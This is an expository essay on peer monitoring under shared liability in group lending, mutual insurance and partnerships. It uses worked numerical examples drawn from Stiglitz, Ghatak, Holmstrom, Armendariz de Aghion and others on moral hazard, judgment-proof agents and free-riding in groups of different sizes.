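# Peer monitoring under joint and mutual liability

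## Shared liability and the problem of careless members

Under joint liability, the members of a group must pay what another member owes but cannot pay. The textbook case is a loan to five borrowers in one village. Each takes a small sum for her own business, and none owns anything a bank would accept as security. If one fails to repay, the other four must make up the difference, so they have a reason to care what she does with her money. They may visit her stall, ask where the cash went, or press her to set aside enough for the next instalment. Economists use the term peer monitoring for the effort one member makes to learn how another behaves and to correct it. Policyholders of mutual insurers, partners in professional firms and owners of American nuclear reactors have also been liable for one another's losses, in different ways. In each case, it is an open question whether the prospect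 of paying gives them enough reason to monitor one another.

The five borrowers resemble the customers of the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which made group lending famous, but less closely than many accounts suggest. Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, describe groups of five from the same village, all of whom lose access to future Grameen loans if one defaults. This penalty does not include paying the defaulter's debt. Under Grameen Foundation's *Guidelines for Establishing and Operating Grameen-style Microcredit Programs*, a manual from about 2010 for organisations that copy the bank, the borrower alone owes the money, and her group should help her but does not have to pay for her. The bank redesigned its loans between the two accounts, which may explain part of the difference. The requirement to repay a neighbour's loan is more a feature of the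 economists' model than of Grameen's stated rules.

### What an outsider cannot see

A bank that lends to each borrower separately does not see how she works. Suppose she borrows 100 and must repay 120, and her business brings in 160 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ordinary effort gives her an 80 per cent chance of success. Extra care would raise the chance to 90 per cent but would take time and trouble that she values at 10. The care is worth taking overall, because it would add 16 to the business's average income. But she keeps only 40 of the 160 after repaying the loan, so she would gain only 4 on average from the care, and she does without it. The bank then loses 4 on average, when it would have earned 8 if she had taken care.

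This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Charging more does not solve the problem. If the bank raises the repayment to 125 to cover its losses, she keeps 35 on success and the extra care is worth only 3.5 to her. Ghatak and Guinnane compare interest to a tax on success, because a borrower with nothing to seize pays it only when the business does well. A house pledged as security would give her something to lose by failing, but she has no house. The bank also cannot write the extra care into the contract, because it cannot easily tell a lazy borrower from an unlucky one.

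Insurers have the same difficulty, and it is greater for some kinds of care than for others. An insurer can cheaply check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but it is much harder to judge how well an electric utility trains the people who run its nuclear plant, an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). If the premium is the same whether the training is good or bad, the insured utility has less reason to pay for good training. A court has to reconstruct what care the defendant took from records and witnesses after the harm has happened.

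In economics, the principal is the outside party, such as a lender, insurer or regulator, that sets the members' contract or rules and is affected by their conduct. In *Microfinance and Mechanism Design* (2010), an analysis of the Grameen method, the principal is the bank that designs the loan.

### When the loss is too large to pay

Even a principal that knew everything might fail to deter carelessness, because people cannot lose more than they have. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages he might owe "judgment-proof." The part he cannot pay does not deter him. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would one of $30,000.

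A person whose assets are smaller than the loss he might cause has too little incentive to take care. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the loss. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes *x + p(x)L*, but a risk-neutral person with assets *y*, where *y* is less than *L*, minimizes *x + p(x)y*. For example, a precaution that costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent saves $4,000 in expected losses, so he ought to take it. If he has only $30,000 in assets, however, it saves him just $1,200, which is less than it costs, so he won't.

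The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which the member owes damages whenever he causes harm. Under a negligence rule he owes nothing if he took proper care, so the precaution eliminates his liability rather than just making an accident less likely. If he has assets of $45,000, the precaution saves him $1,800 under strict liability, which is too little to make him take it, and $2,250 under negligence, which is enough. If he has $30,000, it saves him only $1,500 under negligence, and he remains careless. The negligence rule therefore reduces the problem but doesn't solve it for members with the fewest assets, and it works only if the court can tell whether a member took proper care.

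Shavell adds that people with few assets will take up dangerous activities that they should avoid altogether. For example, a utility with $100 million may build a plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Such people will also buy too little insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Requiring him to insure would protect the victims, but he might then take even less care if the insurer could not observe it.

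### Who pays under each form of liability

Shared liability makes other people's assets available to pay for a loss that one member causes. There are several ways to do this in law and in the economics of groups, and an example shows how they differ. A group has four members, A, B, C and D. A causes an outsider a loss of 100 but can pay only 40. B, C and D did nothing wrong and can pay whatever they owe.

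Under several liability, each member answers only for its own share. Here the whole loss is A's share, so A pays 40, the others pay nothing, and the outsider loses the remaining 60. Where courts divide a loss by degree of fault, lawyers also call this proportionate liability. *NZLC Government response R132*, the New Zealand Government's reply to that country's Law Commission, points out that the claimant bears the risk of defendants who cannot pay. The unpaid 60 is residual liability, the part of a loss left after the responsible party has paid all it can or all the law requires.

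Joint liability makes the group liable for the 60. B, C and D pay 20 each if they split it evenly, and the outsider recovers everything. The contract may also require less than the full amount. In the model in Ghatak's *Screening by the Company You Keep* (2000), a borrower whose project succeeds pays a set extra sum for each partner whose project fails, and the lender chooses the sum. If that sum were 10 here, the group would pay 70 in all and the outsider would lose 30. Lawyers sometimes use "joint" more narrowly, for duties that people can perform only together. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 11*, part of a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, gives the example of a string quartet.

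Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the whole loss from any one of those responsible, who may then seek contribution from the rest. There must be some ground for holding B, C and D responsible, such as a partnership or a contract that all four signed. The outsider can then ignore A and demand 100 from B. Suppose the four have agreed that whoever causes a loss bears it as far as he can, and that the others split any shortfall. B then recovers 40 from A and 20 each from C and D, and ends up 20 poorer. But B must first find the 100 and then collect from the others, and if C and D have no money, B bears the whole shortfall of 60. Under the UNIDROIT rules, B must make all reasonable efforts to collect from a defaulting member before spreading that member's share over the others.

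Under mutual liability, members must pay an assessment after a loss to cover what another member or the common fund cannot pay. Members usually contribute in set proportions. If the four own equal shares of a mutual insurer whose fund is empty, each pays 25, and A keeps 15 of his 40. American insurance statutes limit what a member can owe. The West Virginia Legislature's *Contingent liability of mutual members* makes members liable "pro rata and not one for another", up to a maximum set in the insurer's articles, and the Montana Code Annotated (2023) contains the same formula. New York law, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets an insurer cap a member's liability at no less than one additional annual premium. If each member's liability were capped at 20, the four in the example would raise 80 and leave 20 unpaid.

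| Form of liability | A pays | B, C and D each pay | Outsider's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Joint, for the full amount | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Joint and several, after contribution | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Mutual, equal shares and no cap | 25 | 25 | 0 |

A never pays more than 40, and under the mutual arrangement he pays less. Sharing the loss protects the outsider, but by itself it gives A no new reason to be careful. His conduct will improve only if B, C and D, who now have money at stake, do something about it. Who pays therefore matters in a way it would not if everyone could pay in full. Pommey (2026) makes a related point about the regulation of firms. Under a standard theorem, it doesn't matter how penalties are divided among the people responsible, but the theorem fails once some of them may be judgment-proof.

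### Choosing members, watching them and making them pay

The other members can screen A by refusing to let him join, monitor him by watching and correcting him while he works, and enforce repayment by making him pay when a payment is due or punishing him if he does not. Ghatak and Guinnane add auditing, which means checking whether a member who says he cannot pay is telling the truth. Neighbours may do all of this better than a bank, partly because they know more about one another and partly because they can impose penalties that a bank cannot. A bank can take little from someone who owns nothing, but her neighbours may be able to withdraw their help or company.

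The records of German village credit cooperatives, which Ghatak and Guinnane quote, contain small examples of several of these acts. In screening applications, the cooperative at Diestedde refused a fairly small loan to a skilled artisan in 1888, and the one at Leer approved a loan in 1909 but insisted on a different co-signer. In 1892 Leer gave a borrower more time because he and his son had been ill and potatoes were expensive, a decision that required knowing the family's circumstances. To enforce repayment, Diestedde made a co-signer pay a defaulter's debt in 1889, and Oberdrees expelled a member who had failed to repay.

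All three activities can raise repayment, so we can't tell from a good repayment record which of them produced it. Ghatak shows what screening alone could do, using a model in which borrowers know which of their neighbours are safe and which are risky, the bank does not, and nobody can change how hard they work. Suppose safe projects succeed nine times in ten, risky ones six times in ten, and a successful borrower pays 50 if her partner fails. Exchanging a risky partner for a safe one saves a safe borrower 0.9 × 0.3 × 50, or 13.5, on average. It saves a risky borrower only 9, because she succeeds less often and so has to pay for a partner less often. She therefore cannot offer a safe borrower enough to cover the extra expected payments, so safe borrowers pair with each other and risky borrowers do the same.

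A bank can exploit this by offering a lower interest rate in return for more joint liability, which appeals most to people with safe partners. Suppose a village has equal numbers of safe and risky borrowers, and the rate on individual loans is so high that only the risky ones borrow. Of their projects, 60% succeed. If a joint-liability loan brings the safe borrowers back, the success rate rises to 75%. It would be wrong to credit peer monitoring for this increase, because nobody has watched anybody else and every borrower behaves as she did before.

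Enforced repayment can also be mistaken for successful monitoring. A group may repay every loan on time because its richest member quietly covers the shortfalls, while the careless member stays careless. Most lenders to groups also supervise borrowers closely and promise larger or repeated loans to those who pay, which makes the effect of joint liability harder to isolate. Ghatak and Guinnane found no clear evidence in 1999 on how much of these lenders' success came from joint liability alone. Evidence for monitoring in particular has to show that members learned about one another's conduct and that the conduct changed.

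### When members will watch one another

Under joint liability, B will compare the cost of watching A with what B personally stands to save. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, gave an early formal account of that incentive. If a visit to A costs 3, and cutting the chance of the loss by ten percentage points saves B, C and D 2 each, the three together should want the visit because it saves them 6. But B would save less than the visit costs, so B would rather leave it to C.

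The visit also has to show the visitor how the other member is behaving. In a village it often will. Ghatak and Guinnane cite fieldwork in Bangladesh in which borrowers misstated the purpose of their loans to the bank, while the other members knew where the money went. A partner in a large firm may not know this much about a colleague's work, and there are few warning signs before an accident that happens once in fifty years.

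Knowing that member A is careless helps member B only if B can change what A does, whether through advice, a fine, expulsion or making A's life in the village unpleasant. If none of these matters to A, A will remain careless.

B, C and D may also find it in their interest to protect A. Members can make a side contract, an agreement hidden from the principal that changes how they act or report. B, C and D have a reason to help A hide the loss if the outsider does not yet know who caused it and hiding it would cost them less than the 60 they would otherwise have to pay.

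## Why liability for others gives a reason to monitor them

Making neighbours liable for one another's loans exposes each to a risk that a bank could bear more easily. Stiglitz asked whether better conduct could justify this added risk. His answer depends on what tempts a borrower to misuse a loan and on how much her neighbour can see and prevent.

### A safe project and a gamble

In Stiglitz's model, each borrower can put her loan into a safe project or a risky one, and either yields nothing if it fails. The safe project succeeds more often and earns more on average, so anyone investing her own savings would choose it. But the risky project pays more when it succeeds, and a borrower who repays only if her project succeeds may prefer it because the bank bears much of the cost of failure.

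Suppose the bank needs to get back 108 on average for a loan of 100, and the borrower can choose between two projects. The safe one succeeds nine times in ten and brings in 150 when it does. The risky one succeeds six times in ten and brings in 168. If the bank expects her to choose the safe project, it will ask for 120, since nine-tenths of 120 is 108. But if she owes 120, she keeps 27 on average from the safe project and 28.8 from the risky one. She therefore chooses the risky project, and the bank gets back only 72 on average.

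A higher interest rate makes the risky project more tempting, because a borrower who chooses it pays the interest less often. A larger loan does the same, because in the model the risky project has higher fixed costs and benefits more from extra money. Each interest rate therefore has a largest loan at which the borrower still chooses the safe project. Stiglitz calls the line through these points the switch line.

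The bank lends only up to that limit, which is less than the borrower wants and, in the example, less than 100. She cannot get more by promising to choose the safe project, because the bank cannot enforce the promise. Offering more interest doesn't help either, because the bank knows she would then choose the risky project.

### What a cosigner changes

Stiglitz then gives each borrower one neighbour who also borrows, and the two cosign each other's loans. A borrower who succeeds while her neighbour fails pays the bank an extra sum, and the bank lowers the interest rate in return. If the extra sum is 20, the bank can cut the repayment from 120 to 118 and still average 108, provided both neighbours choose the safe project.

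The neighbours decide together. If both choose the safe project, each keeps 27 on average, as before. If both gamble, each keeps 25.2 on average, because each borrower's chance of succeeding while her neighbour fails rises from 9 per cent to 24 per cent. So they choose the safe project, and the bank can now lend each of them the full 100.

In exchange, each borrower bears more risk. She pays 118 if both projects succeed but 138 if only hers does, which leaves her with 12 instead of 30. Most people would rather pay a steady 120. When the extra payment is very small, the added risk hardly matters to her, because her income is nearly the same in both cases and the lower interest rate makes up for the extra payment on average. But any liability, however small, increases the loan the bank can safely offer. Stiglitz uses this to prove that borrowers gain from a small amount of joint liability.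 He does not prove that they gain from a large amount, where the added risk might outweigh the benefit of a bigger loan.

The fall in the interest rate matters to this result. Ahlin and Townsend (2006), in *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending*, hold the rate fixed and find that more joint liability can push borrowers towards the risky project, because only successful borrowers make the joint-liability payment. Their proof requires that a pair with safe projects be at least as likely as a pair with risky ones to have one success and one failure. This holds if safe projects succeed 50 per cent of the time and risky ones 30 per cent, but not at the rates of 90 and 60 per cent used here.

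Stiglitz also assumes that the neighbours learn about each other's projects with essentially no effort or expense, as a by-product of living close together. He assumes that they keep to their joint decisions, which he thinks social sanctions would ensure. If one of them cheats, the other can force her to reverse course, for example through a clause that puts the loan in default and hands the project's returns to the lender. The model has only two borrowers, who are identical. Their projects succeed or fail independently, and the lender knows how much each has borrowed in total.

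The example depends on the borrowers cooperating. Suppose instead that each chooses for herself and expects her neighbour to play safe. Gambling earns her 28.8 on average, the same as with an individual loan, so she gambles. This raises what her neighbour expects to pay on her behalf from 1.8 to 7.2. Cosigning has not changed her own incentive to gamble, but it gives her neighbour a reason to stop her, since the neighbour loses 5.4 from a gamble that gains the borrower 1.8. Ahlin and Townsend show more generally that pairs who cannot cooperate choose risky projects more often in this model.

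In 1990 Stiglitz credited peer monitoring with much of the Grameen Bank's financial success. His model shows how monitoring could have had this effect, but he did not test whether it did. His later paper with Haldar, *Group Lending, Joint Liability, and Social Capital*, compares Grameen with an Indian lender at the centre of a microfinance crisis and instead emphasises trust, broadly understood, as the essential element in microfinance's early success.

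### When one member will monitor another

Learning about a neighbour's business usually takes an afternoon, or an accountant. A member then has to decide whether the information is worth its cost. Suppose A's carelessness raises the chance of a loss *L* by *d*, and a share *s* of any loss falls on B. Monitoring costs B *m* and corrects A's carelessness with probability *q*. If B is the only peer, B monitors when

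*q × d × s × L ≥ m*.

Suppose the loss is 100, of which A can pay 40 and B must pay the other 60. Carelessness by A adds ten percentage points to the chance of the loss. Monitoring costs B 0.8 and prevents the carelessness half the time. It saves B 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 100, or 3, on average, which is more than 0.8, so B monitors. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | B's average saving | Cost of monitoring | Does B monitor? |
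|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Carelessness adds only one percentage point to the chance of loss | 0.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Monitoring works one time in ten | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| The contract caps B's liability at 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |
| B owns only 15 | 0.75 | 0.8 | No |
| B has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Monitoring requires an expert who charges 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | No |

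*d* measures how much carelessness adds to the chance of a loss, regardless of how likely the loss already is. If storms cause most of the losses, B saves little by watching A. *q* is the chance that B both notices carelessness and corrects it. If B notices it eight times in ten but can correct only half of what B notices, *q* is 0.4. The condition also assumes that A would otherwise be careless. If B thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of that, the saving falls from 3 to 0.75 and B does not monitor A.

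The cost *m* includes more than time and money. Stiglitz mentions the ill will a member incurs by reporting a neighbour who has misused a loan. But the calculation assumes B cares only about averages, and B may be willing to spend more than 3 to avoid the risk of a ruinous bill for 60.

The value of *s × L* depends on how much B actually expects to pay. In the example, monitoring is worthwhile for B only if the expected bill is at least 16. A cap of 30 would be enough if B were certain to have to pay it. If the lender had only an even chance of collecting, the expected bill would be 15 and B would not monitor. Stiglitz considered slow or ineffective courts a major obstacle to peer monitoring in developing countries, and suggested that governments might be able to enforce contracts that private lenders could not.

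The cost of monitoring complicates the case for a small amount of joint liability. Even a tiny liability can improve conduct when information is free, but if monitoring costs 0.8, B will not monitor until the liability exceeds 16, and a liability that large may add more than a negligible risk. Stiglitz acknowledged that members with little at stake in one another's success might do only limited monitoring. Armendariz de Aghion (1999), in *On the design of a credit agreement with peer monitoring*, counts the effort of monitoring as a cost to borrowers, to set against the extra credit it makes possible.

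Members can also vary how closely they monitor. Ahlin and Townsend describe a model by Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane in which one member borrows while another cosigns and can threaten her with penalties. The cosigner adds pressure until the burden of adding a little more equals the benefit to her. Raising her liability leads her to apply more pressure and makes the project safer, even at a fixed interest rate, because the borrower does not pay the extra liability herself. Ahlin and Townsend add that a larger loan has the opposite effect, since it makes risky projects more tempting and the cosigner has to threaten harsher penalties to prevent them.

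In some of Ahlin and Townsend's evidence from Thailand, borrowing groups with more joint liability repaid less reliably, other things being equal, contrary to the simple expectation that more liability improves repayment. However, they measured joint liability by the share of members who owned no land, and landless members may have trouble repaying for other reasons. *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* (2008) reports a more direct test, a randomized trial that found no increase in default three years after a Philippine bank removed group liability. The condition above is for a single peer, and a member of a larger group may save much less by monitoring.

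### Helping a member to take care

Suppose care costs A 5 in the example above. Because A can lose only 40, care saves A 4 on average, so A would rather not take it. A's care would save B 6. B could threaten A, but could also make care cheaper, perhaps by teaching A a quicker way to do the job.

Varian's *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989) compares these two approaches from the principal's point of view. He points out that conduct economists treat as unobservable is often just expensive for the principal to observe, and that people working alongside one another may observe it more cheaply. He then asks whether the principal should prefer a monitor who lowers the cost of good conduct by a dollar or one who raises the cost of bad conduct by a dollar.

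Each monitor makes good conduct a dollar more attractive than bad. The helpful one also leaves the person better off, so the principal can offer slightly less and still find someone willing to take the job or loan. In Varian's mathematics, the helpful monitor is worth *λ + μ* to the principal and the punishing monitor is worth *μ*, where *μ* is the value of making it easier to get people to behave well and *λ* is the value of making it easier to get them to take part. The comparison assumes that both monitors cost the same to employ.

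In the example, if B shows A how to take care at a cost of 3 instead of 5, A will take care without further pressure. A fine of 2 for carelessness would also work as long as A stayed in the group, but it might lead A to leave.

The order in which a lender makes loans can give members a reason to help each other. In another of Varian's models, loosely based on Grameen, one member of a pair borrows first, and the terms offered to the second depend on how well the first does. Some members are more productive than others and can pass on all of their skill at no cost. A skilled member who is due to borrow second will teach her partner only if this leaves her at least as well off as pretending to be unskilled.

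The lender therefore has to keep the terms it promised the second member, even if the first does badly. In that case, the lender can infer that the second is also unskilled, because a skilled one would have helped, and it could profit by changing those terms. But if members expected it to do so, a skilled member would be better off letting her partner fail, and the teaching would stop.

### When sharing a loss makes people less careful

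Shared liability can also weaken a member's own reason to take care. Suppose care costs A only 3. If A must pay the first 40 of any loss, care saves A 4 on average, so A takes care without being asked. Now suppose A and B agree that A will pay only 25 and B will pay 75, much as equal mutual shares reduced A's payment in the earlier group of four. Care now saves A 2.5 on average, so A stops taking it.

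The agreement gives B more reason to monitor, since monitoring a careless A now saves B 3.75 on average. But A used to be careful without supervision, and now B spends 0.8 on monitoring that makes A careful only half the time. The agreement would have done less damage if B had paid only the part of the loss that A could not pay.

Insurers often leave customers to bear part of a loss so that they will take care to avoid it. Family and friends can weaken this incentive by covering some of that part without the insurer's knowledge. In *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), Arnott and Stiglitz found that this help displaces market insurance and leaves people worse off if family and friends know no more than the insurer about how careful each person is. The help is beneficial if they can observe each other's efforts perfectly.

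For example, two brothers each face a possible loss of 100. The probability of loss is 5 per cent with care and 15 per cent without, and care costs 3. The insurer covers 60 of the loss, leaving 40, so care saves each brother 4 on average and both take care. Each then promises to pay half of the other's remaining 40. This makes either brother less likely to bear a full 40 himself, but care now saves each only 2 on average, so both stop taking care.

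At first the promise costs each brother 1 more on average, and he may think that a fair price for some protection against the worst outcome. But the insurer's average payout per customer has risen from 3 to 9. Once it raises the premium to match, each brother is 7 worse off on average than before the promise.

If each brother can see how careful the other has been, he can promise to help only if the other took care. A careless brother would then have to pay the whole 40 himself, so both stay careful and the premium need not rise. They are better protected against a large bill, at no extra average cost. This is demanding, because each brother has to know what the other did before the loss and be willing to refuse him help afterwards.

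Varian reaches a related conclusion about lenders and employers (the principals). When members can insure each other only against outcomes that the principal also observes, their help makes the principal worse off. If a bank makes a borrower's income depend on her harvest so that she will work hard, neighbours who make up her losses after every poor harvest weaken that incentive. The principal gains when members insure each other against risks it cannot see, such as a medical bill that the bank knows nothing about. Sharing that bill makes the borrower's income more secure without weakening her reason to work, and she will accept less favourable terms from the bank because she bears less risk.

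## Free-riding on monitoring and the size of the group

In the earlier example, where B was A's only peer, a visit to A cost B 0.8 and saved B 3 on average. If several peers split the 60 that A cannot pay, a visit still saves 3 in total, but the visitor gets only part of the saving. In a group of four, B, C and D save 1 each, so a visit is still worth its cost of 0.8 to any of them. In a group of eleven, A's ten peers save only 0.3 each, so none of them will visit, even though a visit would leave the ten better off by 2.2 in total.

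Every peer benefits from the visit, including those who stayed at home. Economists call it free-riding when people leave others to bear the cost of something from which all benefit. If *G* is what monitoring saves all the peers together and the group has *n* members, a peer acting alone will monitor only if

*G / (n − 1) ≥ m*.

When *G* is 3 and *m* is 0.8, peers visit A only if there are at most three of them. A fifth group member reduces each peer's saving to 0.75, which is less than *m*, so nobody visits A.

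A larger group also has more members who might be careless, but this encourages monitoring only if one visit can cover several of them. Suppose all ten of B's colleagues would otherwise be careless, and B could check on them all at a single meeting for 0.8. B would go, because doing so would save 0.3 on each colleague, or 3 altogether.

### When each member waits for another

A group of four can fail too, even though a visit is worth its cost to any of A's three peers. Suppose a second visit adds nothing to the first, and B, C and D each decide without knowing what the others will do. B would go if the others were certain to stay at home, because B would spend 0.8 to save 1. But B would rather C went, since B would then save 1 and spend nothing.

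If the three behave alike, they cannot all go every time, because each would then prefer to stay at home. Nor can they all stay at home every time, because each would then prefer to go. In the symmetric equilibrium, each stays at home with the same probability *x*, set so that going and staying are equally attractive. If B goes, B gains 0.2. If B stays, B gains 1 unless C and D both stay too, which happens with probability *x²*. Therefore

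*1 − x² = 0.2*, so *x² = 0.8* and *x* is about 0.894.

The probability that all three stay at home and nobody watches A is *x³*, or 0.8 raised to the power 3/2, which is about 72 per cent. Since a visit corrects A's carelessness only half the time, the peers correct it about 14 per cent of the time. Together they gain 0.6 on average, compared with 2.2 if one of them always visited.

| Members, including A | Each peer's saving from a visit | Chance that nobody watches A |
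|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 28% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 100% |

Part of this decline occurs because the peers split the cost of A's default, which does not happen under every contract. If all members lose their future loans when A defaults, for example, an extra member does not reduce what each of the others loses. Even if a visit saves each peer 1 regardless of how many peers there are, the chance that nobody watches A rises from 72 per cent with three peers to 78 per cent with ten, because each has more people to rely on.

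Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, made the classic argument that larger groups are worse at providing things their members share. He wrote that unless a group is quite small or has some special device such as coercion, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests." The political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes the book as a challenge to the belief that groups tend to act whenever their members would jointly benefit.

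Olson distinguished three kinds of group. In the smallest, at least one member values the shared good enough to provide it alone. In a middle-sized group no member would do so, but one member's contribution still makes a noticeable difference. In a large group, one contribution makes no noticeable difference. The group of four is of the first kind, since any peer would pay for a visit alone, yet A still goes unwatched most of the time. In the group of five, two peers could split the cost of a visit at 0.4 each, but they would first have to agree to do so. Olson also expected the members with the most at stake to provide the good for the rest, which cannot happen here because all members have equal shares.

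### Why sharing the result is not enough

Partners who share a firm's profit have a similar problem with their own work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which people can observe the total output but not each member's effort. He proved that if a team divides its whole output among its members, no rule for dividing it will lead them all to put in the right amount of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a careful version of the proof.

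At the right amount of effort, a little more work would cost a partner as much as it produced. Suppose there are four partners, and each one's last hour of work costs him 10 and adds 10 to profit. To deter a partner from skipping that hour, the rule for sharing profit must cut his share by at least 10 if he does. But nobody knows who skipped it, so the rule must cut all four shares by at least 10, or 40 in total. The partners have to share out all the profit that remains, so their shares can fall by only 10 in total. Border shows that a rule with sudden jumps in pay cannot avoid this problem.

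The same arithmetic applies to losses. If ten peers must cover a shortfall of exactly 60 between them, they pay an average of 6 each. To give every peer as much reason to monitor as a sole guarantor has, the lender would have to charge each of them 60 and collect 600 in total. Cutting off future loans can have a similar effect, because the members may together lose more than the lender is owed.

Holmstrom's solution is for the team to give up part of its output in some circumstances. Suppose full effort costs each of the four partners 60 and produces a total of 400. An owner promises each partner 90 if the total reaches 400 and nothing if it falls short. A partner who shirks loses 90 to save at most 60, so each does better by working as long as the others do. Holmstrom saw administering such schemes as a role for a principal, and as an advantage of firms that partly separate ownership from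 labour.

The scheme is fragile. The owner keeps 40 if the partners meet the target but all 390 if they fall just short and produce 390, so he gains from a narrow miss. A partner who expects someone else to shirk has no reason to work. Bad luck can also leave every partner with nothing. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that such harsh penalties do not work when the link between effort and results is uncertain, and that teams may then need to be smaller.

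Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only their joint output. This is partly because random variation in output hides one person's slacking more easily in a large team. Suppose each person's output varies independently with a standard deviation of 10, and slacking reduces it by 10. In a team of four, the standard deviation of the total is 20, so one person's slacking might be noticeable. In a team of 100, it is 100, and the slacking would be very hard to detect. Rasmusen and Zenger's analysis of American survey data was consistent with an advantage for small teams.

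*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that a team whose members dislike risk can, in some cases, share out all of its output and still get full effort. Its "massacre" contract, which few partners seem likely to sign, punishes every member but one after a poor result.

### Peer pressure in partnerships

Holmstrom's result concerns what a contract can achieve through pay alone. In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, Kandel and Lazear (1992) asked what else might motivate partners, since free-riding would seem to overwhelm profit sharing in any sizeable organisation. They examined how profit sharing interacts with shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring.

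Suppose a partner values an hour of his free time at 10 and could earn the firm 30 by working it. In a firm of four that shares earnings equally, he receives 7.5 of this, so he works the hour only if avoiding his colleagues' disapproval is worth at least 2.5 to him. In a firm of thirty he receives 1, so avoiding it must be worth at least 9. Guilt might move him even when nobody is looking, but he feels shame only if his colleagues find out that he didn't work. They must also be willing to confront him, which is unpleasant, and in the firm of thirty each of them gains only 1 if he works the hour. Each partner may therefore leave the confrontation to the others, which is the same kind of free-riding that peer pressure is supposed to prevent.

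Kandel and Lazear also discuss why partnerships are common among people in similar occupations. Such partners can monitor each other more easily, since a lawyer can probably judge another lawyer's work better than an engineer could with the same effort.

In a simple model of an equal partnership, effort falls as the number of partners grows. Adams, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, shows that effort can instead rise with the number of partners if one partner's effort makes another's more productive. Adams suggests that this may explain why free-riding is substantial in medical and legal practices, where each partner's effort has a separate effect, but less important in manufacturing. Borrowers who run separate businesses are more like the doctors and lawyers in this respect.

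Even a small share of the profit may make people report a colleague. *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* describes an experiment in which workers who shared in profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their peers. Its theory relies partly on reciprocity, the wish to treat others as they have treated you. In the group of eleven, a peer who already knew that A was careless would gain from a report that cost 0.2, as long as it worked as often as a visit. But no one would spend 0.8 to find out whether A was careless.

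### Groups of two, three and twenty

The arguments so far favour very small groups, but Armendariz de Aghion found reasons for a larger one. Her model concerns strategic default, in which a borrower has the money to repay but refuses. A peer who catches the defaulter can impose a social sanction, and if the group does not repay in full, all its members lose access to future loans.

Armendariz de Aghion compared groups of two and three borrowers. Suppose nine projects in ten succeed, independently of one another. In a pair, a borrower who refuses to repay faces a 10 per cent chance that her partner's project has failed, in which case nobody can repay for her and both lose their credit. If she has two partners, the chance that both their projects have failed is 1 per cent. She therefore has more reason to cheat, and her partners have less reason to worry that they will lose future loans if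 she does. Armendariz de Aghion calls this the free-riding effect.

However, three borrowers can share the work of monitoring. If a borrower stays honest only when there is at least a 75 per cent chance that someone is watching her, a single partner must watch her 75 per cent of the time. Two partners acting independently each need to watch her only half the time. But if one stopped, the other would have to watch more often to keep the borrower honest, and this would not be worthwhile for the remaining partner if the bank had already set repayments as high as monitoring could support.

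A second benefit of size, in Armendariz de Aghion's account, is that a peer who stops another borrower from refusing to repay can also avoid covering the refuser's share of other members' failures. Suppose three borrowers owe 100 each. If one has genuinely failed, the other two pay 150 each, and if one of those two refuses, the last must pay 300, or 150 more. If all three have succeeded, a refusal costs each of the others only 50. When nine projects in ten succeed, stopping a refusal saves a successful peer 60 on average, compared with 100 in a pair. In this example, she saves more in the larger group only if projects fail more than half the time.

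She adds a "commitment effect": members of a larger group are more afraid that others will refuse to repay, because each might have to pay for more people. A larger group also protects the bank better against bad luck, since the chance that every project fails drops from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. She warns that lenders may make groups too large to get this protection. She concludes that a group should be neither too small nor too large, but her model does not give a best size. The model also assumes that one successful borrower can repay for everyone, which is much less plausible in a group of fifteen.

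Armendariz de Aghion reports that groups in Thailand had up to fifteen members, and that the Grameen Bank began with groups of twenty and slowly reduced them to five. She attributes both sizes to trial and error. Grameen's experience fits the free-riding argument but does not show that free-riding is why the larger groups did worse. Borrowers do seem to monitor each other in practice. Ahlin and Townsend cite Wydick's research on groups in Guatemala, in which measures of monitoring predicted good repayment more strongly than social ties or group pressure did.

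### Making monitoring someone's job

In the group of four, it may be enough to agree that this month's visit is B's job, because B then knows that nobody else will go, and the visit costs B 0.8 but saves B 1. In the group of eleven, a rota makes every peer better off on average, since each saves 0.3 a round and spends an average of 0.08. But when B's turn comes, B gains 0.5 by staying at home. To prevent this, the others must know whether B went, and either they must be able to penalise B by at least 0.5, or B must expect the rota to collapse and care about losing the benefit of at least three later rounds.

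Armendariz de Aghion describes how, in Latin American credit cooperatives and at Grameen, members took turns monitoring the rest. In her model, it is better for all members to monitor one another if they will join either way. But if monitoring has a large fixed cost, such as a long journey, taking turns halves the average cost for a pair. The lender may then do better with a rota, because borrowers might refuse to join on the same terms if they all had to make the journey every time.

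A group could also assign each member one other member to watch. For B to have the original incentive to watch A, B must bear the whole 60 if A fails, a much greater risk than a one-tenth share. Armendariz de Aghion considers a circle in which each member watches the next. This avoids duplicate visits, but a borrower who hides her income then needs to bribe only one person to keep quiet. If everyone watched everyone, a third member would probably find out.

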